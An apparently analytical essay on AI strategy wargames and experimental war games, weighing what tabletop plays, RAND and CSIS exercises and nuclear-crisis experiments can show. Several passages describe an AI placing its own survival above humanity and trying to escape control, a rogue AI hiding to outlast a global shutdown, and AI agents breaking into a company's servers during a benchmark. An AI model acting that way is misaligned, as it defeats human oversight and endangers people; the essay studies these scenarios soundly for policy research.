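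The results in this list that stay the same across plays are the least informative, because the setup makes them likely. A play that opens just after China has stolen a model is very likely to contain more cyberattacks, and a play in which AI improves at the pace of the forecast is likely to reach superintelligence. The variety of endings is more informative, because the players produced it from the same opening. It is a reason to doubt that anyone can confidently predict a single ending from that situation, including either of the two in *AI 2027*.

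In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes playing the AI in a game with about a dozen people. Other players' roles included a US president, a chief of staff and one man who represented everyone working on AI safety. Each half-hour round stood for a few months, during which Adler's character became more capable. He began by rolling dice to find out what his character valued, and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

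Dice determined the AI's values, so the game is no evidence that a real AI would have them, but Adler could learn how a system with those values might try to succeed. He also points out that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one would probably plan better than he did. If a human playing the AI finds a workable way to escape control, a more capable system could presumably find it too, but a human's failure doesn't show that the system would fail. The first inference depends on the escape being workable, and in the game the facilitator decides whether it is.

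The essay *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* opens its argument with a single play of a game. Its author had joined an exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, along with well-known AI thinkers and current or former government figures. The AI openly went rogue, and the players responded by shutting down AI servers around the world. This took them a few months. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the essay concludes, "We lost."

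The participants did not play out their defeat, however. At the end, they assessed their position and largely agreed that the hidden AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else. Their loss was therefore a forecast, made by informed people who had just spent hours immersed in the story. The essay's observation about the shutdown is more valuable. When the players unplugged everything, they also unplugged the AIs that might have been able to compete with the rogue one. People planning an emergency shutdown can consider that problem whether or not the rest of the play was realistic.

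In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played an adapted version of the AI Futures exercise in Warsaw. The organisers wanted to know whether the movement's strategies would still work if AI advanced quickly amid international tension. The players represented governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein companies, campaigners, funders and the media in four rounds over three hours. The scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

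In the game, campaigners held large protests against the system in several African regions, but these affected consumers much less than cheap, plentiful chicken did. Vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked until American companies developed AI that could replace the strikers, and the US government then ordered that the strikers be dismissed. Funders paused support for some groups as the government threatened the groups' charitable status. By the final round, the United States and China were close to war, and governments cared far more about food supplies than about animals.

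One participant concluded that ordinary campaigning no longer had any effect and that the movement was quickly running out of time to influence the future. The organisers advised building relationships with AI companies and preparing for sudden donations from those companies' newly rich staff. They also wrote that they did not mean the results as a prediction.

The advice makes sense only if something like the storyline is reasonably likely. The play was also a poor test of slow strategies, as the same participant partly acknowledged by saying they did not have time to play out. A campaign that needs a decade to change a law can hardly succeed in four rounds. The organisers noticed that all their runs ended with the United States and China moving towards a major war, whereas the AI Futures Project reports a full world war in only a few cases. The two descriptions use different thresholds,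 but the gap suggests that how often war occurs depends a good deal on who is playing and how the organisers set up the scenario.

### Crises that the organisers supply

In RAND's exercises, players determine less of the story. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four plays of a two-hour scenario that the organisers wrote in advance. Participants play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water systems and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced it to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading around the world.

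In all four plays, participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was behind the attack, they regarded it as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had acted on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. A government could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while seeking its close cooperation, so participants in every play asked for better ways to trace attacks. They also looked for steps that would be useful whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

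The plays are not evidence of whether AI agents will escape control, because the organisers decided that the agents had escaped. Smith and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They explain that they chose this risk because people often describe it as potentially very large, although it is unclear how it would arise. The result about blame is sound because anyone can check on paper that the responses conflict, and the conflict would remain if a state had carried out a conventional cyberattack that looked like the work of an AI. The organisers learned from the plays that the conflict existed and that participants in four different groups saw it as central.

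RAND's researchers differ a little in emphasis about what the exercises show. Rich Girven, writing in a newsletter about the series, says that the goal is preparedness, not prediction, but also that each play adds data and that together the plays form a "growing empirical base for understanding the human side of AI policy". On this view, the exercises are evidence about how people reason and hesitate when technology moves faster than they can follow. That is a claim about the present, but it bears on a future crisis if real officials would reason the same way.

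The number of played games is growing. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) published the first report in the series, on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants on the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers and others for disruption from advanced AI.

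Some of these exercises are mainly meant to benefit the participants. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in a scenario where criminals were exploiting a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. The aim was to help officials engage practically with emerging risks. Smith and colleagues also intend to look for trends, once a scenario has been played enough times, that would let them judge which policies are best. The games would have to be right about the world to be used this way, though not to prepare officials.

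### The argument for learning from plays

None of these users sets out the whole argument for treating plays as evidence. Put together from their various remarks, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has lived through the arrival of advanced AI, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how it will go.
2. Players have to answer opponents who are trying to beat them, so they find moves that an analyst writing alone would miss.
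3. Some storylines recur even though the players differ.
4. Something common to the plays must therefore produce those storylines, and a good candidate is the situation itself, with its rewards for winning and its fear of losing.
5. Real leaders would face the same rewards and fears, so the recurring storylines tell us something about what they might do.

The point about past cases is true of the event as a whole but not of all its parts. Governments have long records of spying, nationalising companies and breaking treaties, all of which occur in the plays, and those records are probably a better guide than a game. Where there is no record, someone who must decide now can reasonably give some weight to a game, provided they remember that it is weak evidence.

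The idea that players find moves analysts miss has better support. The Washington players' shutdown removed their own potential defenders, and the strikers in the Warsaw play lost their bargaining power when AI could do their jobs. Intelligence Rising's facilitators found it surprisingly common for one side to lead in cyber power while the other led in AI research, which left the research leader open to last-minute theft. People can examine such possibilities afterwards without trusting the game, so the users' case is strongest for claims about what is possible.

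Recurring patterns are meant to take the argument further. A pattern that keeps appearing with different players and different dice rolls is unlikely to be due to luck or one person's eccentricity. But besides the situation they represent, the plays share rules, a few facilitators and many of the beliefs that players bring with them, and these could also produce the pattern. The best reply is to point to patterns that nobody wrote into the game. Facilitators presented the Chinese government and Tencent as separate teams and did not tell them to cooperate, yet the players spent most of their turns around the same table, planning together.

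That reply deals with the rules but not with the players' beliefs. Many people in Europe and America believe that Chinese companies do what their government wants, and players who believe this will act on it. If the belief is correct, the game's result is correct too, but only because it repeats what the players already thought. In such cases, a recurring pattern is about as strong evidence as an informed group's opinion.

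Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that experts in international relations would expect many of the patterns they report, but not others. A pattern that experts already expected probably reflects knowledge available without the game. We could learn more from an unexpected pattern, but it is also more likely to come from a quirk of the rules.

Agreement between separately designed games would be better evidence than agreement among plays of one game, and there is a little of it. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising list the theft of model weights or research secrets among the most common events in their plays, and the AI Futures Project always sees cyberattacks in its exercise. Both games sometimes include an invasion of Taiwan. The agreement on theft counts for less because the AI Futures exercise opens after a theft has already happened. The Warsaw play adds no independent support because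 its organisers adapted the same exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop and run such games so that people can compare the lessons.

### Which claim each user makes

Users of game results seldom say whether they mean that a storyline is possible, plausible or probable, or that one condition makes it more likely than another, but their wording and how they use the storyline usually make this clear. One participant who played two versions of the AI Futures exercise made a clearly comparative claim. In one version, an unusually capable and worried US government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and capable government, and the AIs won easily. The participant attributed the difference to China having much less leverage.

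| Use of the result | Claim | How well the plays support it |
|---|---|---|
| A trailing state could attack before a rival deploys its most advanced AI (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Plausible | Fairly well, since players repeatedly took this step and could explain it by their fear of permanent domination |
| Late cyber operations are a response one can reasonably anticipate (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Probable | Weakly, because frequency in a game need not match frequency outside it |
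| Political instability in the United States makes AI more dangerous (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | Comparative | Weakly, because the players' uncertainty explains the variety equally well |
| Runaway competition will drive reckless adoption (Axios) | Probable | Very weakly, since the study reports what players did and gives no chance for the real event |
| *AI 2027* is a best guess that wargames helped to inform (AI Futures Project) | Probable | Unclear, because wargames were one of five inputs and nobody can separate their effect |
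| An AI could survive a worldwide shutdown (*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*) | Possible | Well as a route to consider, but the defeat itself was the players' forecast |
| A pause works if the United States leads it and fails if China does (the participant in two versions) | Comparative | Very weakly, with one play of each |
| Officials' preferred response changes with the suspected attacker (Smith and colleagues) | Comparative | Well for the participants, because all four groups reacted to nearly the same scenario |
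| Ordinary campaigning for animals loses its force under threat of war (the Warsaw organisers) | Comparative | Weakly, because every run moved towards war and there was no peaceful run to compare |

The same storyline can move up this scale as it passes from one person to the next. In the study, a state that is behind "could" launch an attack, which is a claim of plausibility. The facilitators add that their concern about military conflict has grown significantly, which suggests that they also consider it more probable than they used to. In Axios, the race that the findings describe "will" lead to reckless adoption. Nobody reported a false result, but each restatement left out a condition, such as the absence of a treaty or an imminent deployment.

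The comparative claims would be the most useful to a government, because it could use them to decide what to change, but most of them are also the least secure in the table. The two versions of the AI Futures exercise differed in more than which country led the pause. In one version, China also regarded American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The participants may have differed in skill, and chance helped to choose the AI's goals. Any of these could have decided who won. RAND's comparison is more secure because the suspected attacker changed within the scenario while the participants stayed the same, although the organisers also made small changes to the scenario between plays.

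## The view that games become evidence when run as experiments

The two versions of the AI Futures exercise differed in too many ways to show what decided the outcome. Since the late 2010s, a group of political scientists has been building experimental games, which avoid this problem by varying one condition and holding the rest fixed.

In *Next-generation wargames* (*Science*, 2018), Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues made an early case for this view, arguing that cheap game-building software and cloud computing would let researchers collect large sets of human decisions that other researchers could check. In *Wargaming for International Relations research* (2022), Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider recommended games to political scientists as a way to study rare events that leave little evidence.

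On this view, the main problem with ordinary wargames is that organisers play them only once. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) accept games for teaching or exploring, but think people often mistake exploratory games for analytical ones. If a game in which software advises on nuclear decisions ends in nuclear war, nobody can tell whether the software contributed unless other groups play the same game without it.

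### How researchers turn a game into an experiment

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, describe a game that shows the method well. They wanted to know whether cyber operations against the systems that control nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They wrote down rival predictions. Players who fear for their own control systems might strike first, or uncertainty might make them cautious. Alternatively, players who trust their own cyber weapons too much might become aggressive.
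2. They wrote one crisis for everyone. Two invented nuclear states with equal forces, Our State and Other State, dispute a territory called Gray Region. In a mild scenario, Other State takes control of the region. In a severe one, it invades Our State and readies its nuclear forces.
3. They chose what to vary. Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching its nuclear weapons. Some learned that they had a vulnerability, meaning that Other State had such a weapon against them. Teams could have both, either or neither, which made four conditions.
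4. They assigned players to teams of four to six at random, and teams to conditions at random. Chance then spreads cautious and aggressive people across the conditions.
5. They gave every team the same response form, with space for a written plan and a list of sixteen possible actions. Players also filled in individual surveys about their reasons.
6. They compared the four groups on outcomes they had defined beforehand, such as using nuclear weapons or putting them on alert.

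Nobody played Other State or ruled on whether a team's plan worked. The organisers also told the teams that their choices in the mild scenario would not affect the severe one. Every team therefore faced the same situation, which a facilitator who improvised consequences could not have guaranteed.

In all, 580 people played in 115 teams at places including the US Naval War College, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. No team used nuclear weapons in the mild scenario.

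| Condition | Nuclear alert, mild scenario | Nuclear use, severe scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The evidence that the exploit mattered for nuclear use is fairly strong. Judging by the percentages, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the exploit. If the exploit made no difference and half the teams had it, all nine would be teams with the exploit only about once in 500 times. The gap between 21% and 11% is much less reliable, because it amounts to about three teams. Chance could also explain the difference in alerts in the mild scenario.

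The surveys and written plans help explain the result. Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60% in the mild scenario and 48% in the severe one believed it had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted their weapons would work. In the severe scenario, 39 of the 43 teams that wrote about disabling the rival's nuclear forces relied on the cyber exploit to do it. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is the greater danger, although they had described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly identical, equally uncertain terms.

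Some teams responded to the vulnerability by letting lower-ranking commanders launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch. These teams avoided an early strike but increased the risk of an accidental one.

### A trial with military AI

In early 2023, the Futures Lab at CSIS ran a similar trial about military AI with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the players advised Green State, whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons.

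The organisers split the players at random into two groups in separate rooms. Their briefings differed only in the intelligence estimate of Purple State's AI, which was known to one group and unknown to the other. Purple State followed a script that made it escalate in every round, though the players didn't know this.

In the first round, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded by how escalatory they were. In the second round, Purple State struck an airfield and a naval base in Orange State, killing four Green State advisers. In the third round, it launched large conventional attacks on both countries. After each attack, players chose a military response, decided which part of Purple State's military network to target and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

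CSIS compared players who knew about the rival's AI with players who didn't. It found no statistically significant difference in the kinds of response they chose in the first round, how escalatory those responses were, which part of the network they targeted or how they rated the nuclear risk. In both groups, more than 60% of players combined several instruments of power. The groups differed significantly in the third round, when players who knew about the AI chose limited strikes and the others chose a stronger conventional response. Some of those who didn't know argued for "escalating to de-escalate".

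According to CSIS, the main result is that varying levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, and it argues that this runs against the view of AI as inherently escalatory. The trial can't support that argument, because it varied what players knew about the rival's AI, and both groups faced a rival that had some. Testing whether AI makes a crisis more dangerous requires a comparison with a rival that has no AI, which CSIS suggests including in future trials.

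Failing to find a difference among 29 people is also weak evidence that none exists, because only a large effect would be likely to show up. Mid-level responses made up 60% of choices in the group that didn't know about the rival's AI and 36% in the group that did, a gap of 24 percentage points. The players also discussed the crisis in their rooms before answering, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. If both sessions used two rooms, the trial is closer to a comparison of four conversations than of 29 individuals.

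The third-round difference calls for similar caution. CSIS reports six main comparisons. Even if the players' knowledge had no effect, six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one result that passes the usual 5% significance threshold. The result is a good reason to run the trial again with more people.

### 425 games and a survey

In a much larger experiment, Reddie and Goldblum (2023, *Evidence of the unthinkable*) collected 425 plays of SIGNAL, an online game in which three people compete against each other on a map of hexagons. Over five rounds, players score points by building towns and bases, gathering resources and keeping their territory. Two of the three have nuclear weapons. The rules determine the result of every move, so the game needs no facilitator.

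Reddie and Goldblum tested whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. In 209 games, the two nuclear players had only high-yield weapons. In the other 216, they also had a precise low-yield weapon and one that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse. The researchers then surveyed 208 people on a similar question, using short descriptions of crises like those in the game. The percentages below follow from their regression results.

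| Measure | High-yield weapons only | Smaller weapons as well |
|---|---|---|
| Games with any nuclear use | 73% | 73% |
| Games with nuclear use before the last round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey respondents who recommended nuclear use | 33% | 64% |

Low-yield weapons made almost no difference to nuclear use in the game but nearly doubled the share of survey respondents who recommended it. Facing opponents who could retaliate may have made the players think differently. But nearly three-quarters of games included nuclear use anyway, which left less room for low-yield weapons to increase it, and the survey and the game had different participants. In their Lawfare article, Goldblum and Reddie write that they found some support for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely, but most of that support comes from the survey.

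The second row of the table gives a rate for the last-move aggression Rubel warned about. In about one in eight games with only high-yield weapons, players used nuclear weapons in the last round but not before.

### What a controlled comparison supports

These experiments can support a claim such as "the exploit made these teams more likely to use nuclear weapons in this crisis", but they can't show how likely nuclear use is in the world. About 9% of teams used nuclear weapons in the severe scenario of the cyber game, while 73% of SIGNAL games with ordinary weapons included nuclear use. Averaging these rates wouldn't give the risk of nuclear war, because they differ due to the crises, rules and rewards the designers chose. Schneider and colleagues, for example, deliberately took their teams to the brink of nuclear war.

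Repeating a game shows which ending is most common in the game. That ending is also the most likely in the world only if the game has the right starting conditions, and repetition can't test whether it does. Goldblum and Reddie blur this distinction when they contrast a one-off game, which shows a potential future, with repeated games, which might show the most likely one.

Even the size of an effect may not carry over from one situation to another. In the cyber game's mild scenario, the exploit made no difference to nuclear use because nobody used nuclear weapons. In the severe scenario, the exploit raised nuclear use from zero to 21% among teams without a vulnerability.

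The experimenters themselves are unsure how to describe what they have learned. Tecott (2022), reviewing the article by Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider in *Article Review 157*, notes that they encourage scholars to test theories with games but tell designers to aim for realism rather than prediction. Tecott asks whether testing a theory isn't closely tied to at least probabilistic prediction, and thinks they may be underselling their method. Tecott is right about comparative claims. An experiment showing that an exploit makes teams more aggressive gives some reason to expect the same of governments, provided that real leaders would react as the players did.

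The experiment is then better evidence than a single vivid play, because its result could have gone the other way. If the teams with vulnerabilities had been the ones to use nuclear weapons, Schneider and colleagues would have had to accept the theory that fear leads to a first strike.

### What control costs

Traditional wargamers can reply that experimental control removes the free play that makes a game worth running. A menu of 24 options leaves players little chance to add the unlisted factors that Hanley valued. CSIS acknowledges restricting the options so that it could compare the groups statistically. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, argues that much of a game's value lies in how and why players decide, especially if they play only once or twice. A tick on a form records little of this, so the essay treats the discussion after the game as essential.

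Some of these experiments may not be games at all. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' own definition, as Tecott reports it, requires outcomes with consequences that motivate the players. But in the cyber game no opponent responds, and in the CSIS trial the opponent escalates whatever the players do. Both are close to surveys that people answer after a long discussion. The cyber game shows that teams with an exploit make bolder plans, but it can't show whether they would back down once the other side retaliated.

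Experimenters answer partly by using different games for different purposes. Goldblum and Reddie would use open-ended games to explore a problem and find questions, then controlled games to answer them. They concede that the demands of the experiment limited their creativity in designing SIGNAL, but say it was much easier to collect data and answer their question as a result. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues argue that how much realism to trade for control should depend on the question.

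Experimenters can also leave players some freedom in a controlled game. SIGNAL's rules are fixed, yet players asked one another for promises not to use nuclear weapons first, and made and broke alliances. In the cyber game, teams could use their written plans to propose actions that the designers had not offered. A little over 30% of the teams without an exploit still included a cyberattack on the rival's nuclear control systems in their plans for the severe scenario.

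Those teams acted as if they had the exploit that the researchers had withheld, which probably made its measured effect smaller. Letting teams play freely therefore made the comparison less clean, but it also showed how readily people assume that such an attack will work, which Schneider and colleagues count among their most interesting findings.

How much this trade-off matters depends on the claim. Showing that an attack on a data centre is possible requires players who can invent a route to it, which is hard to do from a fixed menu. If the claim is that inspections make such attacks less likely, researchers need a comparison, and improvised games are hard to compare because each play differs in dozens of ways. Experiments also test only the conditions that researchers think to vary, so they depend on open-ended games or other sources for ideas.

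### An experimental AI strategy game

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an AI strategy game that randomly assigns players to different conditions and simulates how governments and companies respond to the arrival of advanced AI. Girven reports 52 plays of nine scenarios on RAND's platform, but repeating a scenario without random assignment doesn't make it an experiment. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and funders to pay for more experimental wargames on AI and nuclear decisions, a related but narrower subject.

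The nearest thing to an AI strategy game run as an experiment is much simpler. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each participant represents a technology company and plays against an anonymous competitor. In each round, both choose whether to develop their technology safely or unsafely, and the company with the most development steps at the end achieves "technological supremacy". As the title indicates, falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development. This agrees with what facilitators saw in Intelligence Rising, which was designed separately. But the players could not negotiate, inspect a competitor or appeal to a government, so the result can't show whether any of those would help.

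*Thumb on the scale* (2026) is closer to an AI strategy game in subject. It uses a matrix-style exercise about a July 2026 incident in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The seven roles include the laboratory, a regulator, rival laboratories and the next generation of AI agents. Scripts replace real players in every role, so that the researchers can compare how different adjudicators rule on the same 378 moves. They call the exercise a test bed for adjudication rather than a wargame.

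An experimental AI strategy game could test the claim that a government behind in AI is less likely to attack a rival that is ahead if it can inspect the rival's work. Every team would play the government that is behind and receive the same briefing about a rival close to finishing a decisive system. The organisers would tell half the teams, chosen at random, that inspectors could enter the rival's data centres, and the other half that they could not. Each team would write a plan and choose from a list of actions, such as offering a treaty, stealing the model, cutting off chip supplies or bombing the data centres. Before the first game, the organisers would decide which of these actions counted as an attack.

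They would also have to decide how the rival responds. A scripted rival would keep the comparison controlled, while a team of human opponents would show whether attacks continue after retaliation. In either case, fixed rules could determine the results of moves, as in SIGNAL. The game should end at a point the players can't foresee, because many of the most quoted choices in Intelligence Rising came on the last turn. Players in the AI race experiment, for example, know only that the game lasts at least five rounds and ten on average.

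Running such a game with experts would take a lot of their time. RAND's exercises have taken more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 27 for each two-hour play. At that rate, 100 plays would require 2,700 hours from people who are hard to recruit. The organisers also could not adjust the scenario between plays, so they would lose some of the variety that makes RAND's exercises useful to participants.

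Language models could play thousands of games cheaply, and researchers have begun to use them. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a game in which AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries in a border crisis, and argue that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports behavioural differences between 107 national security experts and simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. A large experiment with AI players could therefore measure very precisely how inspections change the models' choices, but it would still be uncertain whether human officials would react the same way.

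## How far results repeat the facilitator's own beliefs

Experimental games can do without a facilitator because their designers decide the results of moves in advance or leave results out. Most AI strategy games need one to rule on moves the designers did not foresee. If those rulings rest on the facilitator's opinions, the game's findings can repeat what the facilitator already believed. This circularity can occur even when the organisers are honest and careful.

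### The adjudicator as the dominant player

In 2013, Downes-Martin, who taught at the US Naval War College, argued that the usual methods of adjudication fail on unfamiliar problems for two reasons. Organisers wrongly treat adjudicators as impartial controllers, and they treat the players' decisions as the main product of the game.

In a 2011 conference talk on the same argument, Downes-Martin began with a case where adjudication works. In a fight between small units, physics and the statistics of many past fights limit what can happen. The adjudicators work out the range of possible results, then either roll dice or choose the result that gives the players the problem the sponsor cares about. If they choose, their opinions have some influence, but only within the range set by physics and past fights.

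No such statistics exist for a regional nuclear war fought partly with information operations, because nobody has ever fought one. The adjudicators have to decide what could happen, what does happen and what each team hears about it. The players then respond to a world made up largely of these decisions. This makes the adjudicators the dominant players, and in Downes-Martin's words they make up the rules "from a position of ignorance".

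Organisers usually respond by giving the adjudicators expert advisers. Downes-Martin replies that the advisers have no experience of the new problem either, and that if they know more than the players, they should be playing. He also cites psychological research in which the least competent people rated themselves well above average, and research suggesting that experienced people overestimate their control over events that depend on chance. Senior experts, whom organisers like to invite, may therefore be confident about questions where their experience doesn't help.

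He then compares these conditions with the risk factors for scientific fraud, which include career pressure and a belief that one already knows the answer. The comparison is harsher than necessary, because an adjudicator with a firm opinion will produce the same circular result without wanting to deceive anyone.

The arrival of advanced AI fits his description of an unfamiliar problem at least as well as his own example does. In the teaching slides *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, Mouat, the head of a British military wargaming school, sorts the clashes that have to be resolved in a game. Adjudicators have trial data or historical odds for missile strikes and large battles. Mouat calls politics, influence, cyber operations and deeply held beliefs "unmeasurable", and most policy moves in an AI strategy game belong in that group.

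An adjudicator's procedure can also change a result, whatever the adjudicator believes about the world. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk about Cold War political-military games, in which American officials almost never used nuclear weapons. In one exception, the players on the Soviet side had submitted a pre-emptive strike as a contingency plan, and the control team carried it out without asking them for the final order. A member of the audience suggested that the control team should have asked, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. The players said that they might not have used the weapons if they had had more time to talk. The launch was therefore partly a decision by the people running the game, not just by the Soviet team.

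### Why players' reasons may be worth more than their decisions

Players decide in response to what the adjudicators tell them, so their decisions depend on the adjudicators' beliefs. Downes-Martin argues that players' beliefs are a better product of a game than their decisions. People tend to keep their beliefs even when the evidence contradicts them, so a player will probably bring the same beliefs to a real crisis. He recommends recording why players acted, what message they meant to send and how their opponents understood it.

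For each move in a 2009 nuclear wargame at the Naval War College, the organisers compared the messages one side meant to send with those the other side received, and the response the first side wanted with the one it got. They did not collect the same information from the adjudicators, although Downes-Martin thought it would have been easy.

In an AI strategy game, the American team might announce a pause in development to reassure China, and the Chinese team might take the announcement as cover for a secret project. The misunderstanding would come from the players, whatever the facilitator thought of pauses. An observer could learn that a pause without inspection may not reassure anyone, even if the facilitator's account of the next two years was absurd.

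Downes-Martin wants to study players' reasons, but he relies on research suggesting that people don't know what moves them. He partly acknowledges this weakness in a diagram accompanying his talk, where he describes people's statements about their beliefs as unreliable. Comparing messages avoids some of this difficulty, because players can write down the response they expect before they see the actual one and have anything to explain away. He hypothesizes that beliefs carry over from games to real life, but the 2009 game did not test this.

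*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how professional wargames fail, also advises analysts to treat events in a game only as signs of how the players were deciding. Downes-Martin and Rubel were co-authors, so this is the same school of thought rather than independent support. In the study, Downes-Martin estimates that 90% of a game's data is in the players' heads and says that organisers will lose it if they don't collect it immediately.

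### What a facilitator's belief does to a percentage

Suppose the team playing a trailing government tries to sabotage the leader's data centres in 90% of plays. One facilitator thinks sabotage would work 80% of the time and rules accordingly, so it succeeds in 72% of plays. Another thinks it would work 20% of the time, so it succeeds in 18%. The players behaved identically in both cases. The facilitators supplied the success rates, so the only new information from the plays is how often players attempt sabotage.

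A reader who sees only the 72% can't work out the 90%, because 72% would also result if players always attempted sabotage and it worked 72% of the time, or if they attempted it in 72% of plays and it always worked.

The gap widens when a storyline needs several rulings. If it needs three such moves in a row, and players attempt each one 90% of the time, the storyline occurs in 37% of the first facilitator's plays and 0.6% of the second's. A fourfold difference in belief about one move becomes a 64-fold difference in how often the storyline occurs. Many storylines that people quote from AI strategy games have this form. For example, spies discover a secret project, then an attack succeeds, then a rival retaliates.

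The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the successful sabotage supports the claim that sabotage would work in reality. If the facilitator would have made the same rulings whether or not sabotage would really work, the ratio is 1 and the result is no evidence either way. But the facilitator may be an expert. Suppose such experts hold the generous view in 75% of the cases where it is right and 25% of the cases where it is wrong. Learning that this expert holds it then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise someone's belief in it from 20% to 43%. They could have learned the same thing by asking the expert, and another 50 plays would add no further evidence.

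The facilitator influences even the 90%, because players act on the situation the facilitator describes. A government that doesn't hear about the leader's progress, for example, has no reason to attack. Players also learn what a facilitator will allow. If two cyber operations fail in the first hour, a sensible team will try something else, so the facilitator's scepticism reduces the number of attempts on record. Attempts made before players learn the facilitator's habits are therefore better evidence of what they would do unprompted.

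### Which findings the rules of Intelligence Rising supplied

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the relevant rules and examples of play from Intelligence Rising beside the patterns they report, so readers can check fairly directly for circularity. Some of the patterns nearly restate the rules or rulings.

One reported pattern is that players could fully nationalise AI companies in China but not in the West. When the American team tried it, the facilitators required extra checks, such as a test of internal stability to represent opposition in Congress, or a contest of soft power with the company to represent its lawsuits. If a team rolling three dice has about a 70% chance of passing one check, it has about a 50% chance of passing two. Players who know about the extra checks may also stop trying to nationalise companies.

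The facilitators were probably right that American institutions make nationalisation difficult. In 1952, for example, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. But a game in which facilitators made nationalisation difficult doesn't add to that evidence.

This assumption also affects a larger conclusion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that nationalisation solves the coordination problem most effectively, and that China generally had more success at coordinating internally towards safe AI, largely because it could nationalise its companies more easily. Much of that difference comes from what the facilitators demanded of each government, rather than from anything the 43 plays revealed about China's strategic position.

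The finding that governments lag behind companies has a similar origin. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead and generate new problems unless governments took the initiative. The technology tree includes ready-made "concerns", harms that follow from particular AI applications until players deal with them. Each government has only two policy actions for every two years of events. The designers also made technology advance faster than their own median forecasts, so that players would consider that they might be surprised. Late government reactions under these conditions are roughly what the designers expected.

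But the rules let governments prepare for harms in advance, and most players didn't. They saw new technology cause new harm several times in a game and still addressed the last harm instead of preparing for the next one. Some were working on misinformation and data governance while companies were already pursuing the most advanced systems. This repeated failure to prepare is a finding about the players, but a narrower one than "governments can't keep up with AI".

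| Reported pattern | What the rules or the facilitator supplied | What the players supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation is harder in the United States than in China | Extra checks on American attempts | The decision to try, usually late in the game |
| Governments react slowly | Fast technology, ready-made harms and two policy actions per turn | Repeated failure to prepare for the next harm |
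| Global stability falls | A score, starting at 7 out of 10, that unaddressed harms and hostile acts reduce | The hostile acts and the neglect |
| American elections upset agreements | An election every two turns, which a dice roll settles after allowing for circumstances | How the new president behaves |
| Several teams finish together | Public breakthroughs that open the next step to everyone, some of which the facilitator announces as independent discoveries | The choice to deploy |
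| The side in second place attacks | Conditions for winning, and the result of any spying that exposes the leader's project | The decision to attack |
| Parties cheat on treaties | A secret question to each party about whether it will comply | The decision to cheat |
| China and Tencent act as one | Nothing, since facilitators presented them as separate teams | The whole pattern |
| No team delays its final system over safety | A reward for deployment, and an explicit offer of delay | The refusal to delay |

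The last three patterns depend most on the players, but the facilitator's influence differs among them. The facilitator's secret question would show a team that had never considered cheating on a treaty that it could cheat, so the game probably overstates how often parties do. On final deployment, the facilitator's question pointed towards caution, but no team took up the offer. A result that goes against the facilitator's prompting is stronger evidence about the players than one that follows it.

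How reckless players seem when they refuse to delay depends partly on the odds of safety that the facilitator gave them. A team that expects a 95% chance of a safe system is taking a much smaller gamble than a team that expects 50%, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that facilitators differed slightly in how they decided whether an advanced system was safe.

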